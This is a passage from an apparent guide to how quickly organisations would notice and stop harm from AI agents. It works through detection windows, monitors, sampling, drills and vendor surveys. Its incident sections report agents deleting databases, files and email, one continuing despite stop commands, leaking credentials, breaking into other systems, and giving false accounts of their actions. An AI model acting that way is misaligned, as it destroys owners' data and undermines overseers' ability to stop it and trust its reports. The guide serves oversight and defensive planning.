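Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers complaints and grants refunds. Because of a false story about lost parcels, the agent starts paying 40 wrong refunds an hour, at an average of $60 each. The shop loses $2,400 an hour, or $40 a minute. It has decided it can bear a loss of $5,000, so the available time is 5,000 ÷ 40 = 125 minutes. If stopping the agent takes 35 minutes, the detection window is the remaining 90 minutes.

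After those 90 minutes the agent has paid 60 wrong refunds, worth $3,600. It pays another $1,400 while someone is stopping it, which brings the total to $5,000. An alert set to go off at $5,000 would be too late, because the shop would lose $6,400 by the time the agent was stopped.

If the payment program refuses to pay more than $500 an hour in refunds of any kind, the available time becomes 10 hours and the detection window 9 hours and 25 minutes. The agent is as easy to fool as before, but the shop has more time to notice. However, customers with genuine claims may have to wait when many write at once. This cap is still too high for a night when nobody is watching. If the staff leave at 6 p.m. and come back at 8 a.m., the agent can lose $7,000 before anyone arrives.

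The formula assumes that the loss starts at zero and grows at a constant rate. If cleaning up after any such failure costs $1,000 in accountants' fees, only $4,000 is left for wrong refunds, so the available time falls to 100 minutes and the window to 65. The window also shrinks if the loss accelerates. If customers tell each other about the refunds and the rate of wrong refunds doubles every hour, starting from $2,400 an hour, the loss passes $5,000 after about 77 minutes, and the window is only about 42.

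### Setting the tolerable loss

Someone has to decide the tolerable loss, because it can't be measured. Preferably this is the person who would have to find the money or explain the loss to customers, which at the furniture maker is the finance director. The agent's owner is a poor choice, because a higher figure makes the agent look safer and saves the owner work.

Winn Schwartau, who devised a similar calculation for computer networks in the 1990s, wants the system administrator to estimate the possible damage with risk managers, lawyers and auditors. That seems right for the estimate, but such a group can't decide how much loss is acceptable unless one of its members has the authority to accept it.

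One way to find the tolerable loss is to ask the director whether losing $1,000 would change anything, then $5,000, then $50,000, until the answer is that the company would have to postpone a purchase or talk to its bank. The tolerable loss should be below that amount. It helps to compare it with limits the company already has. If an employee needs a second signature for any payment above $2,000, it would be odd to let an agent lose $50,000 before anyone looks.

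The figure applies to one failure, so the director should also consider how often failures might happen. Four failures a year at $5,000 each cost $20,000. Several agents can also fail at once. If three of them use the same model and an update makes them all easier to trick, the company could lose three times the figure for one failure.

Some harms are better counted in hours of outage or in people affected than in money. For some, such as exposing customers' door codes, the tolerable loss might be zero. The law may set a deadline for noticing or reporting a harm, but a company can meet that deadline and still lose more than it can bear.

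The director should set the tolerable loss before anyone calculates the window. Suppose the online shop checks its refunds every three hours and then learns that it has only 90 minutes before losses exceed the tolerable amount. It could raise that amount to $8,600 so that the three-hour checks appear frequent enough, even though its finances haven't changed.

The same meeting can settle who may stop the agent. Schwartau recommends that management agree in advance on what the administrator will do under which conditions, before calling managers or lawyers. He has seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy. If the online shop's night clerk has to find a manager to approve the shutdown, the time spent searching is part of the 35 minutes.

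### If the rate of harm could be ten times higher

The shop's rate of 40 wrong refunds an hour is a guess. If it is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the available time changes by the same factor, but the response time does not. The table shows the window for the shop's 35-minute response and for a program that stops the agent within a minute of an alert.

| Wrong refunds an hour | Loss an hour | Available time | Window if stopping takes 35 minutes | Window if stopping takes 1 minute |
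|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $240 | 20 h 50 min | 20 h 15 min | 20 h 49 min |
| 40 | $2,400 | 125 min | 90 min | 124 min |
| 400 | $24,000 | 12.5 min | −22.5 min | 11.5 min |

At the lowest rate of harm, two checks a day would be enough, and the shop's response time barely matters. At the highest rate, no monitor is fast enough unless the shop can also stop the agent faster.

Estimating the rate more precisely may be difficult, but the shop can avoid much of that work by calculating the rate at which its window shrinks to zero. This happens when the agent loses $5,000 in 35 minutes, which is about $8,570, or 143 refunds, an hour. The administrator may be able to find out whether the agent could ever pay refunds faster than that, for example by looking up how many requests the payment program accepts. If it couldn't, the shop has at least some time to notice.

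A cap on hourly refunds guarantees a minimum amount of time before the harm is done. With a limit of $500 an hour, that time is at least 10 hours, whether the agent would otherwise have paid 40 wrong refunds an hour or 400.

If an agent's rate has no cap, it is reasonable to try the tenfold rate first. If the harm would still come to light in time, the owner needs no better estimate. Otherwise the company has to decide whether a better estimate or a cap would be cheaper. Planning around the highest imaginable rate could be expensive, as worst-case assumptions have been in building security. According to *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (2013), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, planners traditionally added up how long each barrier would delay an intruder, paid little attention to uncertainty, and assumed worst-case times that were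 often unrealistic. The resulting systems needed a lot of money and staff.

### The same reasoning in three older fields

#### Time-based security

Schwartau published his version for computer networks in *Time-based security explained* (1998). Its central formula is P > D + R, where P is the time a protective barrier holds, D is the time until someone or something detects the attack, and R is the time a reaction then takes to stop it. This is the same as the formula above, because detection has to take less than P − R.

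In a later article, Schwartau illustrates this with a jewellery shop. One blow of a hammer breaks the window, so it gives no protection and P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second, and the robbers assume that the police will take two minutes to arrive. That gives them 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much they can steal in that time.

Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long their protections would hold. The company then calculates the exposure, D + R, and estimates the damage. In his example, a system detects an attack in 10 seconds, an alert takes two minutes to reach somebody, that person needs five minutes to get to a computer, and the repair takes two minutes. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He admits that real delays can be much longer and mentions notifications that took up to 64 hours, about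 the length of a weekend.

The same calculation works for the online shop. If someone checks the refunds every hour and needs 35 minutes to stop the agent, the exposure is at most 95 minutes and the loss at most $3,800. This version is useful when a company knows how fast it reacts but hasn't yet agreed on a tolerable loss.

#### Timely detection at guarded sites

Engineers who protect nuclear sites follow a rule that *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia, calls the principle of timely detection. Once an intruder is first detected, the guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs to finish. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's route where detection still leaves the guards enough time. Aragon shows three reasons the guards may arrive too late, which are late detection, too little delay and a slow response.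 In this report's terms, the detection time is too long, the available time is too short or the response time is too long.

In an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training course *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, thieves need 130 seconds to steal nuclear material, and guards need 50 seconds to reach them.

| Thieves' step | Time for the step | Time left afterwards |
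|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence | 30 s | 100 s |
| Get through the building door | 25 s | 75 s |
| Get through the storeroom door | 25 s | 50 s |
| Pack the material | 15 s | 35 s |
| Leave the building | 15 s | 20 s |
| Cross the fence again | 20 s | 0 s |

An alarm at the building door leaves the guards 25 seconds to spare. If the alarm were at the storeroom door instead, they would arrive just as the thieves got away. The course rates the site as likely to detect the thieves leaving the building, and very likely to recognise them correctly once it has. It still gives this step the lowest possible score, because the guards can no longer reach them. A company can similarly place its most reliable check at the end of an agent's task, too late to stop the harm.

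In another exercise from the course, guards need 140 seconds, but only 100 seconds remain once the thieves are through the building door. The site adds cameras, a second door that takes 25 seconds to break through, and restraints on the containers that take 60 seconds to cut. The restraints raise the remaining time to 160 seconds, which is enough. The second door also slows the thieves down, but it doesn't add to the remaining time because the course starts counting after they have broken through it.

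The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) lists "delay after detection" among its principles. By the same principle, holding an agent's payment overnight does not help if the first alert arrives when the bank releases the money. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) counts an alarm as detection only once an operator has assessed it.

Oak Ridge's course also warns that numerical results can look more accurate than the data behind them. That warning applies to the online shop's figure of 90 minutes.

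#### Timeliness in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't secretly divert civil nuclear material to make bombs. Its reasoning is similar, though the times are much longer. Instead of a tolerable loss, it uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which making a bomb can't be ruled out (8 kg for plutonium). The available time corresponds to the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

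The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets goals for how quickly inspectors should discover that nuclear material has been diverted, and uses them to decide how often to inspect. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA states that detection should take roughly as long as converting the material into weapon components, at least in states where it hasn't ruled out secret facilities.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection (2001) |
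|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

By the stricter arithmetic used here, some of these goals are too slow. A state with plutonium metal could finish the bomb's parts about three weeks before the time allowed for detection runs out, and the goals leave no time to respond. There is some slack, because the conversion time excludes transport and bomb assembly. Still, an organisation that copied this method for its agents would have to subtract its response time when setting its detection goals.

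The significant quantity is a good model for setting a tolerable loss because it is based on how much material a bomb needs, not on how much missing material inspectors can easily detect.

The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once or within a short time, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, inspectors can find signs of an abrupt diversion by verifying the stock between regular inventories, and signs of a protracted one by evaluating the material balance over the whole period. The glossary defines detection time as the time available for detection, which is closer to what this exercise calls the detection window.

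The furniture maker's duplicate payments to its varnish supplier resemble a protracted diversion, because they take 50 weeks to add up to the tolerable loss. A thorough check of the accounts once a year could therefore come two weeks too late, but a check every six months would leave plenty of time.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

The biggest difference is speed. Oak Ridge's fastest guards need 50 seconds to arrive, and PocketOS lost its database in nine. Even if an alarm had gone off at the start, guards that fast would have been 41 seconds too late. Guards can interrupt thieves between two doors, but the deletion was a single request, so nobody could have interrupted it halfway. When an agent finishes in seconds, a company can rely on people to respond in time only if something outside the agent delays the effect.

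A thief also has to cross a fence before reaching anything valuable, and the alarm can go off there. An agent already has a valid credential, which makes it more like an employee who steals. Schwartau explicitly leaves insiders out of his network example. Oak Ridge's course covers them, but for nonviolent insiders it usually rates only the chances of detection and correct assessment, because it assumes they will stop when confronted. An agent may carry on after someone has noticed, so the time people take to respond matters as much as it does with an armed intruder.

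Some agents give a warning before the harm. *StepShield* (2026), a test of programs that monitor agents, records the step at which a monitor raises the alarm, whereas many tests record only whether it does. In one of its examples, a monitor that raises the alarm at step 4 of 20 prevents 80% of the harmful actions that would follow. That figure matches the share of steps still to come (16 of 20), so it measures the harm prevented only if all steps are about equally harmful. An alarm at step 4 would be too late if the agent had deleted the database at step 3.

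Barriers and guards also change little, so engineers can measure how long a torch takes to cut through a vault door and use the result for years. But an agent may become much faster when its vendor replaces the model or when the company runs ten copies of it, and either change can make last month's detection window wrong.

A company can respond to an alert faster than guards can, because guards have to travel, while a program can suspend an agent's credential within a second or so. If the agent is paying hundreds of wrong refunds one after another, or leaking customers' details a few at a time, this could prevent most of the harm. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it with a single request.

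## Estimating and testing how fast the organisation would notice

The online shop has 90 minutes to notice its agent's wrong refunds. To find out whether it would, the owner can estimate the detection time by breaking it into separate delays, most of which they can look up or measure. This works better than asking people how fast they would notice, which usually produces a hopeful guess.

### From the first wrong refund to the person who recognises it

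Suppose the shop has a monitor, in this case a small program that looks for unusual refunds. Six things have to happen after a wrong refund:

1. The payment program writes a record of it.
2. The record reaches the monitor.
3. The monitor checks the record.
4. The monitor raises an alert.
5. A clerk reads the alert.
6. The clerk understands that the agent is paying refunds it shouldn't.

Writing the record and raising the alert take almost no time at this shop, but the record takes 5 minutes to reach the monitor, which runs once an hour. The alert then waits 45 minutes in a queue, and the clerk who opens it takes 20 minutes to look through the refunds and recognise the pattern.

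| Delay | At worst | On average |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the record | 5 min | 5 min |
| Wait for the hourly check | 60 min | 30 min |
| Alert in the queue | 45 min | 45 min |
| Recognising the problem | 20 min | 20 min |
| Detection time | 130 min | 100 min |

The two columns differ only in the wait for the check, which depends on when the record arrives. At worst, the shop notices 40 minutes too late and loses $6,600 by the time it has stopped the agent, more than the $5,000 it can bear. On average, it notices 10 minutes too late. It notices in time only if the first record arrives in the last 20 minutes before a check, which happens in one case out of three. The owner should plan for the worst case, because the first record is as likely to arrive just after a check as just before one.

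The breakdown also shows where the shop could save time. A check every 15 minutes would cut the worst case to 85 minutes, just inside the window. A monitor that checks every record instantly would still leave 70 minutes of delivery, queue and recognition, so a system truthfully sold as real-time monitoring could still leave the shop unaware of a problem for more than an hour.

The table assumes that one wrong refund is enough to trigger the alert. Most monitors have a threshold, because without one the staff would get too many false alarms. If the shop's monitor raises an alert only when the past hour's refunds exceed the usual amount by $1,000, wrong refunds have to accumulate for 25 minutes first. If they have accumulated for only 24 minutes when the monitor runs, the alert has to wait for the next check an hour later. The threshold raises the worst case to 155 minutes and the average to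 125. If the agent paid only 15 wrong refunds an hour, or $900, the alert would never go off, and the loss would pass $5,000 in about five and a half hours.

The 45 minutes in the queue apply only while somebody is at work. If the staff work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, they are there for 50 of the week's 168 hours. An alert that arrives just after 6 p.m. on Friday waits almost 62 hours for someone to arrive. If alerts were equally likely at any time of the week, this wait would average nearly 14 hours, before the 45 minutes began. The owner can usually calculate the actual delays from the alert system's records of when each alert arrived and when somebody opened it. A delay that only one alert in twenty exceeded is a safer estimate than the average.

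Twenty minutes to understand an alert may also be optimistic. Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. More than six in ten believed they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent did the day before, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. But the clerk doesn't need a full reconstruction to suspend the agent, so a company can shorten this step a lot by letting the clerk stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

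### How long a random sample takes

When harm looks too much like normal work for a simple program to detect, a company may ask a person to read a random sample of the agent's cases. Suppose an agent handles 500 cases a day and does harm in 10 of them, and a reviewer reads 2% of all cases, or 10 a day. The sample contains an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 harmful cases a day, so the reviewer sees the first one after 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days on average. By then the agent has done harm about 50 times.

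The reviewer will often take longer than the average to see a harmful case. The chance that the reviewer has seen none of the first n harmful cases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 149. At 10 harmful cases a day, it takes about 15 days before the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer has seen one. As a shortcut, the owner can estimate the number of days by dividing 3 by the average number of harmful cases in the daily sample (3 ÷ 0.2 = 15).

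A reviewer may see a harmful case without recognising it. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the harmful cases they see, the effective sampling rate falls from 2% to 1.4%. The average time to notice then rises to about 7 days, and it takes about 21 days to be 95% confident of noticing.

This calculation assumes the reviewer's misses are random, like lapses of attention. If the reviewer instead misses the same kind of case every time, perhaps because nobody has explained the rule the agent is breaking, a larger sample won't help. The company can estimate the share of errors the reviewer catches by adding 20 cases with known errors to the reviewer's pile and counting how many the reviewer marks. If the reviewer marks 14, the estimate is 70%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The owner should also look at which six the reviewer missed.

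The time between reviews adds a further delay. Dayos, the Singapore company whose agent resolves IT requests, audits a cross-section of those requests biweekly. If that means every two weeks, a mistake made just after an audit stays hidden for up to 14 days, even if the next audit includes it.

Sampling is a reasonable way to notice small, frequent mistakes, but it is of little use for rare ones. If the furniture maker's agent pays the varnish supplier twice about once a week and someone reviews 2% of payments, the first duplicate reaches the reviewer after 50 weeks on average, by which time the firm has lost about €50,000. It would take nearly three years for the chance of sampling at least one duplicate to reach 95%. Even then, the reviewer could recognise the duplicate only by looking up the earlier payment. At the same review rate, a harm that happens once, such as a single email containing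 the whole customer database, has a 2% chance of being sampled.

### Who would notice first

Many agents have neither a monitor nor a reviewer, so the owner has to work out who else might notice. For the furniture maker's three harms, the answers might look like this.

| Who might notice | Redirected timber payments | Duplicate varnish payments | Leaked door codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor | None exists yet | None exists yet | None exists yet |
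| A colleague | By chance, since each payment matches a genuine invoice | By chance | Unlikely, since the agent sent no email |
| A supplier or customer | The merchant, after about 21 days | The supplier has little reason to complain | A customer, perhaps after a burglary |
| An outsider | The bank, if the new account looks suspicious | Nobody | Someone who comes across the data |
| The month-end accounts | Only if someone asks the merchant for a statement | Only if someone compares payments with deliveries | No |

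The detection time for each harm is the earliest entry in its column that the owner can defend. For the timber payments, that is 21 days. The other two columns have no entry that anyone could defend, so the owner should write "unknown" for those harms and treat them as ones the firm would notice too late.

Month-end accounts help less than people tend to expect. In the timber case, the ledger shows an invoice and a payment, and the bank statement shows the same amount leaving the account, so the books balance. Only a document from outside, such as the merchant's list of unpaid invoices, reveals the error. A monthly check is also slow. If the accountant needs eight days to close the books, an error made on the first of a 31-day month can go unnoticed for up to 39 days.

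A complaint may never reach a person, because the online shop's agent answers complaints. A customer who writes in, puzzled by a refund for a parcel that did arrive, will be writing to the agent itself. The shop needs another way for people to report problems, such as a phone line or mailbox that a person handles.

Few companies seem to think they depend on outsiders to tell them when an agent oversteps. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, only seven (3.5%) said they most often first learned of an overstep from a customer or partner. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 8% would catch one only at a scheduled review and 4% only after measurable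 damage. These small shares are mildly reassuring, but the survey can't count oversteps that nobody has reported yet.

### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

The table has no row for the agent, although agents usually finish a task with a summary of what they did. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at the security firm NormCyber, warns in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that everything went fine. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* mentions that an agent at Replit, a coding platform, gave a false account of its actions.

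Such a report can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, because the agent writes it from the same text that led it to act. If a forged email has convinced the invoice agent that the timber merchant has a new bank account, the agent will report that it paid the merchant. Asking it to double-check is unlikely to help, because it will compare the payment with the supplier record it has already changed.

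Cragg recommends logging every action in the systems the agent uses, in a store that the agent can't alter, and checking results against those logs. The logs are good evidence of what the agent did, but not of whether it should have done it. The payment program will record the redirected payment as successful, since the money reached the account it was sent to. To discover the fraud, somebody has to compare the account number with the one in the original contract.

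Somebody also has to look at the logs. In the same article, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says that OpenAI had all the logs when its agents broke into other organisations' systems and still didn't catch them. He suggests that a better test of visibility is whether the company would catch the agent.

### What companies claim about their own speed

Four companies that sell security or monitoring products have run surveys on questions related to how quickly an organisation would notice harm from an AI agent. An owner who has no measurements may be tempted to borrow a figure from them.

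| Company behind the survey | Who answered | Main answer | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix | 600 chief information security officers | About 7 hours to detect and 8 to respond | Insider incidents of all kinds |
| ServiceNow, results for India | 500 security leaders | 36% contained an incident within 24 hours | Security incidents involving AI agents |
| WanAware | 600 IT and security leaders | 80% say they can detect and contain an incident in under 8 hours | Cyber incidents in general |
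| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders | 31% don't know whether they had a breach | AI security breaches in the past 12 months |

Trellix's figure comes closest to a detection time. If the online shop were as slow as Trellix's respondents, its agent would run for 15 hours and lose $36,000. But the figure is only partly about agents, since Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that AI or other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of the insider incidents on average, and careless or malicious people for the rest. All the respondents work at companies with more than 1,000 employees, which are more likely than a furniture maker to have somebody watching at night. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* says that an independent agency carried out the survey for Trellix in August and September 2026. It also reports that only 40 of the 600 respondents came from the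 United Arab Emirates, so the 6.1 hours that Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026) gives for that country is less precise than it looks.

Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute study in which 354 organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, more than a hundred times Trellix's 15 hours. The two studies may count different things. Ponemon chose organisations that had suffered at least one material incident, and a company may consider an incident contained only long after it has stopped the person or program responsible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, Ponemon interviewed 8,750 practitioners and catalogued 7,490 incidents, which seems more solid than asking 600 executives for a typical time. However, that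 study was also published by a vendor, DTEX, which sells tools for managing insider risk. The discrepancy is so large that neither number is safe to copy into a register.

ServiceNow's survey is about agents, but it measures how quickly organisations contained incidents rather than how quickly they noticed them. ETV Bharat's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026) reports that 92% of the Indian organisations surveyed had an incident in the past year and that 36% of those contained it within 24 hours. It is unclear whether the 24 hours begin when the harm starts or when somebody notices it. If they begin when the harm starts, the figure covers both detection and response time. If they begin when somebody notices, it covers only response time, and an incident that ran unnoticed for a month but took an hour to stop would count as contained within 24 hours.

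ServiceNow gives the same 36% for its worldwide survey of more than 3,700 senior decision-makers, and ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports it for Britain. All three figures come from the same research programme, so they don't independently confirm one another. A more useful result is that 51% of the Indian organisations have automated real-time detection of unusual agent behaviour, while 67% can't act on it automatically, so at many of them an alert has to wait for a person.

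WanAware's 80% is based on what respondents said they could do, which they didn't have to prove. WanAware (2025) contrasts it with IBM's figures for data breaches, which took an average of 181 days to notice and another 60 to contain. The comparison is a little unfair, because a data breach in IBM's report is probably worse than the incident most respondents had in mind. The difference between ranks is more informative. IT managers had 65% net confidence in their company's readiness, but the analysts who handle incidents had only 19%. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* describes a similar split in a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which used identical wording for both groups. In that survey, 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk. An owner who wants a realistic estimate should therefore ask the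 person who reads the alerts.

HiddenLayer's result points to a deeper problem with all such averages. A company that doesn't know whether it had a breach can't say how long it took to notice one, so the surveys miss the slowest cases. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, notices seven of them after 7 hours each and hasn't yet noticed the other three. It would truthfully tell Trellix that its average was 7 hours. If the other three come to light after 60 days each, the true average is about 18 days.

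HiddenLayer's numbers are a bit shaky. Its 2026 press release describes 31% as "over a third" and gives a sample of 250, while its page *AI Threat Landscape 2026* mentions more than 500 security professionals. Still, Check Point, another vendor, found something similar among 1,042 professionals. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* reports that 24% of them couldn't confirm whether they had had an AI incident because they lacked visibility. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents also admitted withholding breach reports for fear of a backlash, which makes it doubtful that people are frank with a pollster about slow detection.

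Small changes in a question can change the answer considerably. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers in which 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. "Would you notice?" is also vague, so owners should expect the answer to be too favourable.

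The vendors, by contrast, benefit from pessimistic results, because they sell more if companies look unprepared. They choose the questions and put the most alarming answers in the headline. The two biases don't cancel out predictably, so nobody can adjust the figures to correct for them. The figures are useful mainly for challenging an estimate. If the owner of an agent at a small firm with no night staff claims the firm would notice within an hour, somebody should ask why it would be faster than 600 large companies believe they are.

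### Replacing the estimate with a measurement

A company can measure its detection time by staging a harmless version of the harm and timing how long people take to notice and stop it. Confidence in its own readiness seems to be a poor substitute for such a drill. Immersive, which sells these exercises, found in its *2025 Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* that 71% of organisations considered their readiness programmes mature, although key measures of their performance had not improved over the year.

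The staged event has to look real to the monitor and the staff but harm nobody. The online shop could create orders for invented customers whose payment cards belong to the shop, then issue 40 refunds of $60 in an hour. At the furniture maker, someone could redirect payments for an invented supplier to the firm's second bank account. The amounts should be realistic, because a monitor that flags large payments won't flag a test payment of €1. For a data leak, the company can put invented customers in the database and send their details to a website it owns.

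It is usually best for a person to carry out the staged action with the agent's credential, so that the records look the same as if the agent had done it. The tester could also try to trick the agent with a forged email, but if the agent doesn't fall for it, the company learns nothing about how fast its staff would notice.

The people who would have to notice the problem shouldn't know about the drill, because knowing would make them watch more closely than usual. Somebody with the authority to call it off must know, and so must the person timing it. Telling the bank or payment provider is also wise, because its fraud team might otherwise block the shop's account. The company should decide beforehand when to end the drill if nobody reacts. If it stops after eight hours, the result is "more than 8 hours", and nobody should later enter it as 8.

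The timekeeper notes the time of each step as well as the total. At the online shop, the result might be as follows.

| Delay | Estimate | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the record | 5 min | 6 min |
| Wait for the hourly check | Up to 60 min | 22 min |
| Alert in the queue | 45 min | 95 min |
| Recognising the problem | 20 min | 35 min |
| Detection time | Up to 130 min | 158 min |
| Stopping the agent | 35 min | 50 min |

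The shop was lucky in this drill, because the monitor happened to run 22 minutes after the first record arrived. If that record had arrived just after a check, the same team would have taken 196 minutes to notice. The slower stop shortens the detection window from 90 minutes to 75, so the detection gap is 121 minutes at worst, three times the estimate. A real failure of this length would have cost $9,840. The shop also learns that it would gain most by getting someone to open alerts sooner.

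The clock should keep running until the agent has stopped. The clerk shouldn't be told it is a drill until then, so that the company can learn whether the clerk can find the right button, has permission to press it, and knows whom to call if it doesn't work. Afterwards the timekeeper tries one more refund with the old credential and checks for payments still in the queue. If the refund goes through, the agent could have kept issuing refunds too. Stopping a working agent delays real customers, so a company may want to hold its first drill at a quiet hour.

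If the plan relies on undoing the harm, the drill should include that too. Only 30% of organisations in an Economist Enterprise study had robust, tested ways to roll back an agent's harmful actions, according to results carried by the Australian news agency AAP. Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, supported the study.

NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security* (2025), a survey of more than 160 security leaders, found that 19% tested their agents with simulated attacks, while 42% monitored their agents' activity. Simulated attacks usually test whether the agent can be fooled. If a company doesn't warn its staff beforehand, it can also measure how long they take to notice the attack.

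### What a single drill cannot show

Passing one drill is weak evidence of how often the team would succeed. Even a team that would be too late 19 times out of 20 has a 5% chance of passing one drill. If the team passes ten drills in a row under similar conditions, the shop can be 95% confident that the team would be too late in no more than about 26% of cases. That limit falls to 14% after 20 passes in a row and to 5% after 59. A single failure is more informative, because it proves that the team can be too late and usually shows which step was slow.

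A drill on Tuesday morning also doesn't show what would happen on Friday night, or when the one clerk who understands refunds is on holiday. The shop should repeat the drill at different hours and with different people on duty, including at least one weekend, and after any change to the model, the monitor or the staff rota. The first few weeks after a drill are a bad time for another, because everybody is still watching for problems.

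A drill's result applies only to the kind of harm that the company staged. A team that notices a burst of wrong refunds within two hours might not notice a steady 15 an hour within a month. The person who designs the drill often knows what the monitor checks for and may unintentionally stage something it can easily catch. It helps if someone who has never seen the monitor's rules designs the event, starting from the sentence that describes the agent's worst plausible harm.

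Few companies will hold 20 full drills, but a company can test the slowest steps separately. The shop could send a harmless test alert at 20 random times over a month and note when somebody opens each one. That takes a few minutes a day and covers nights and weekends. If five of the 20 go unopened until the next morning, the shop knows it can't rely on a person to notice wrong refunds at night, however well its daytime drill went.

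## How long it took to notice in recorded incidents

Incident records show how long organisations took to notice real harms, while a drill shows how quickly one team notices a staged one. Few accounts of incidents give all the dates, however. The date of public disclosure is usually the easiest to find, but it is also the least useful.

The cases with the clearest dates come from AI laboratories testing their own agents, often with safeguards switched off. Cases from ordinary use are closer to a company's own situation, but the accounts are less detailed.

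### Agents doing ordinary work

| Incident | Harm started | Who noticed, and when | Harm stopped | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant exposes passwords | First of 10 sessions, date not given | The agent wrote about it in one session; the sessions spanned three weeks | Not given | Date not given |
| Agent deletes a researcher's email | Late February 2026 | The owner, at once | When she reached her computer | Date not given |
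| Internal data exposed at Meta | Mid-March 2026 | Not given | After two hours | By 30 March 2026 |
| Agent deletes PocketOS's database | April 2026 | The founder, who was watching | After nine seconds, when the deletion was complete | By 29 April 2026 |
| Agent deletes a developer's files | Not given | The developer, from the agent's message | After 103 seconds, when the deletion was complete | Date not given |
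| Agent deletes a professor's notes | Not given | The professor, after lunch, from the agent's message | Before he returned | November 2026 |

The password case lasted longest, probably because nothing stopped working. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions sent it to a settings file for an access token. The file also contained production passwords and credentials for two other internal systems. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. In one session it wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

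Each session exposed everything in the file, so noticing the first one would not have prevented the exposure. But the company could then have changed the passwords and moved them somewhere the assistant didn't read, and the other nine sessions would have exposed nothing new. The company took up to three weeks to notice, or longer if nobody read the assistant's message promptly. The case is hard to check because it comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, and TechRadar doesn't name the company.

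Summer Yue, the Meta researcher, noticed at once that the agent was deleting her email, so all of her loss came from the time it took to stop it. She had first tried the agent on a test account, where it worked correctly, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. In her real mailbox, the agent seems to have exceeded its working memory and lost her instruction to ask before acting, as Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI* reports. She typed several commands to stop, but the agent carried on until she ended the program at her computer. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Neither article reports how many minutes this took.

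The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, as Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* points out. The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch during a routine task. Mallett (2026) covered the deletion on 29 April in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, so the public heard about it within the month. Even if the founder had been asleep, the car rental firms that relied on the software would presumably have reported the outage soon.

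The Meta case is the least certain of the six. Hoodline's *San Diego Upstart Races to Rein in Rogue AI After Meta Meltdown* (2026) places it in mid-March and gives its internal severity label, "Sev 1". Employees without permission could see sensitive company and user data for a reported two hours. That figure comes from Claw Times, a minor outlet that credits The Information and The Guardian. If the figure is right, it includes both detection and response, so detection took less than two hours.

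In half of these cases, the agent's own message seems to have been the first sign of trouble. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* recounts a Reddit post, since deleted by its author, about a developer who lost 48,218 files and then found a message that began "Craig — stop and read this". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked an agent to update page numbers and came back from lunch to a note saying it had deleted his syllabus and lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox.

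These agents could recognise their mistakes afterwards, unlike an agent deceived by a forged email. Agents that break rules on purpose may also keep quiet. According to Platformer, METR searched the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering alerting a human. A confession is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one doesn't show that nothing went wrong.

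### The attack on Hugging Face

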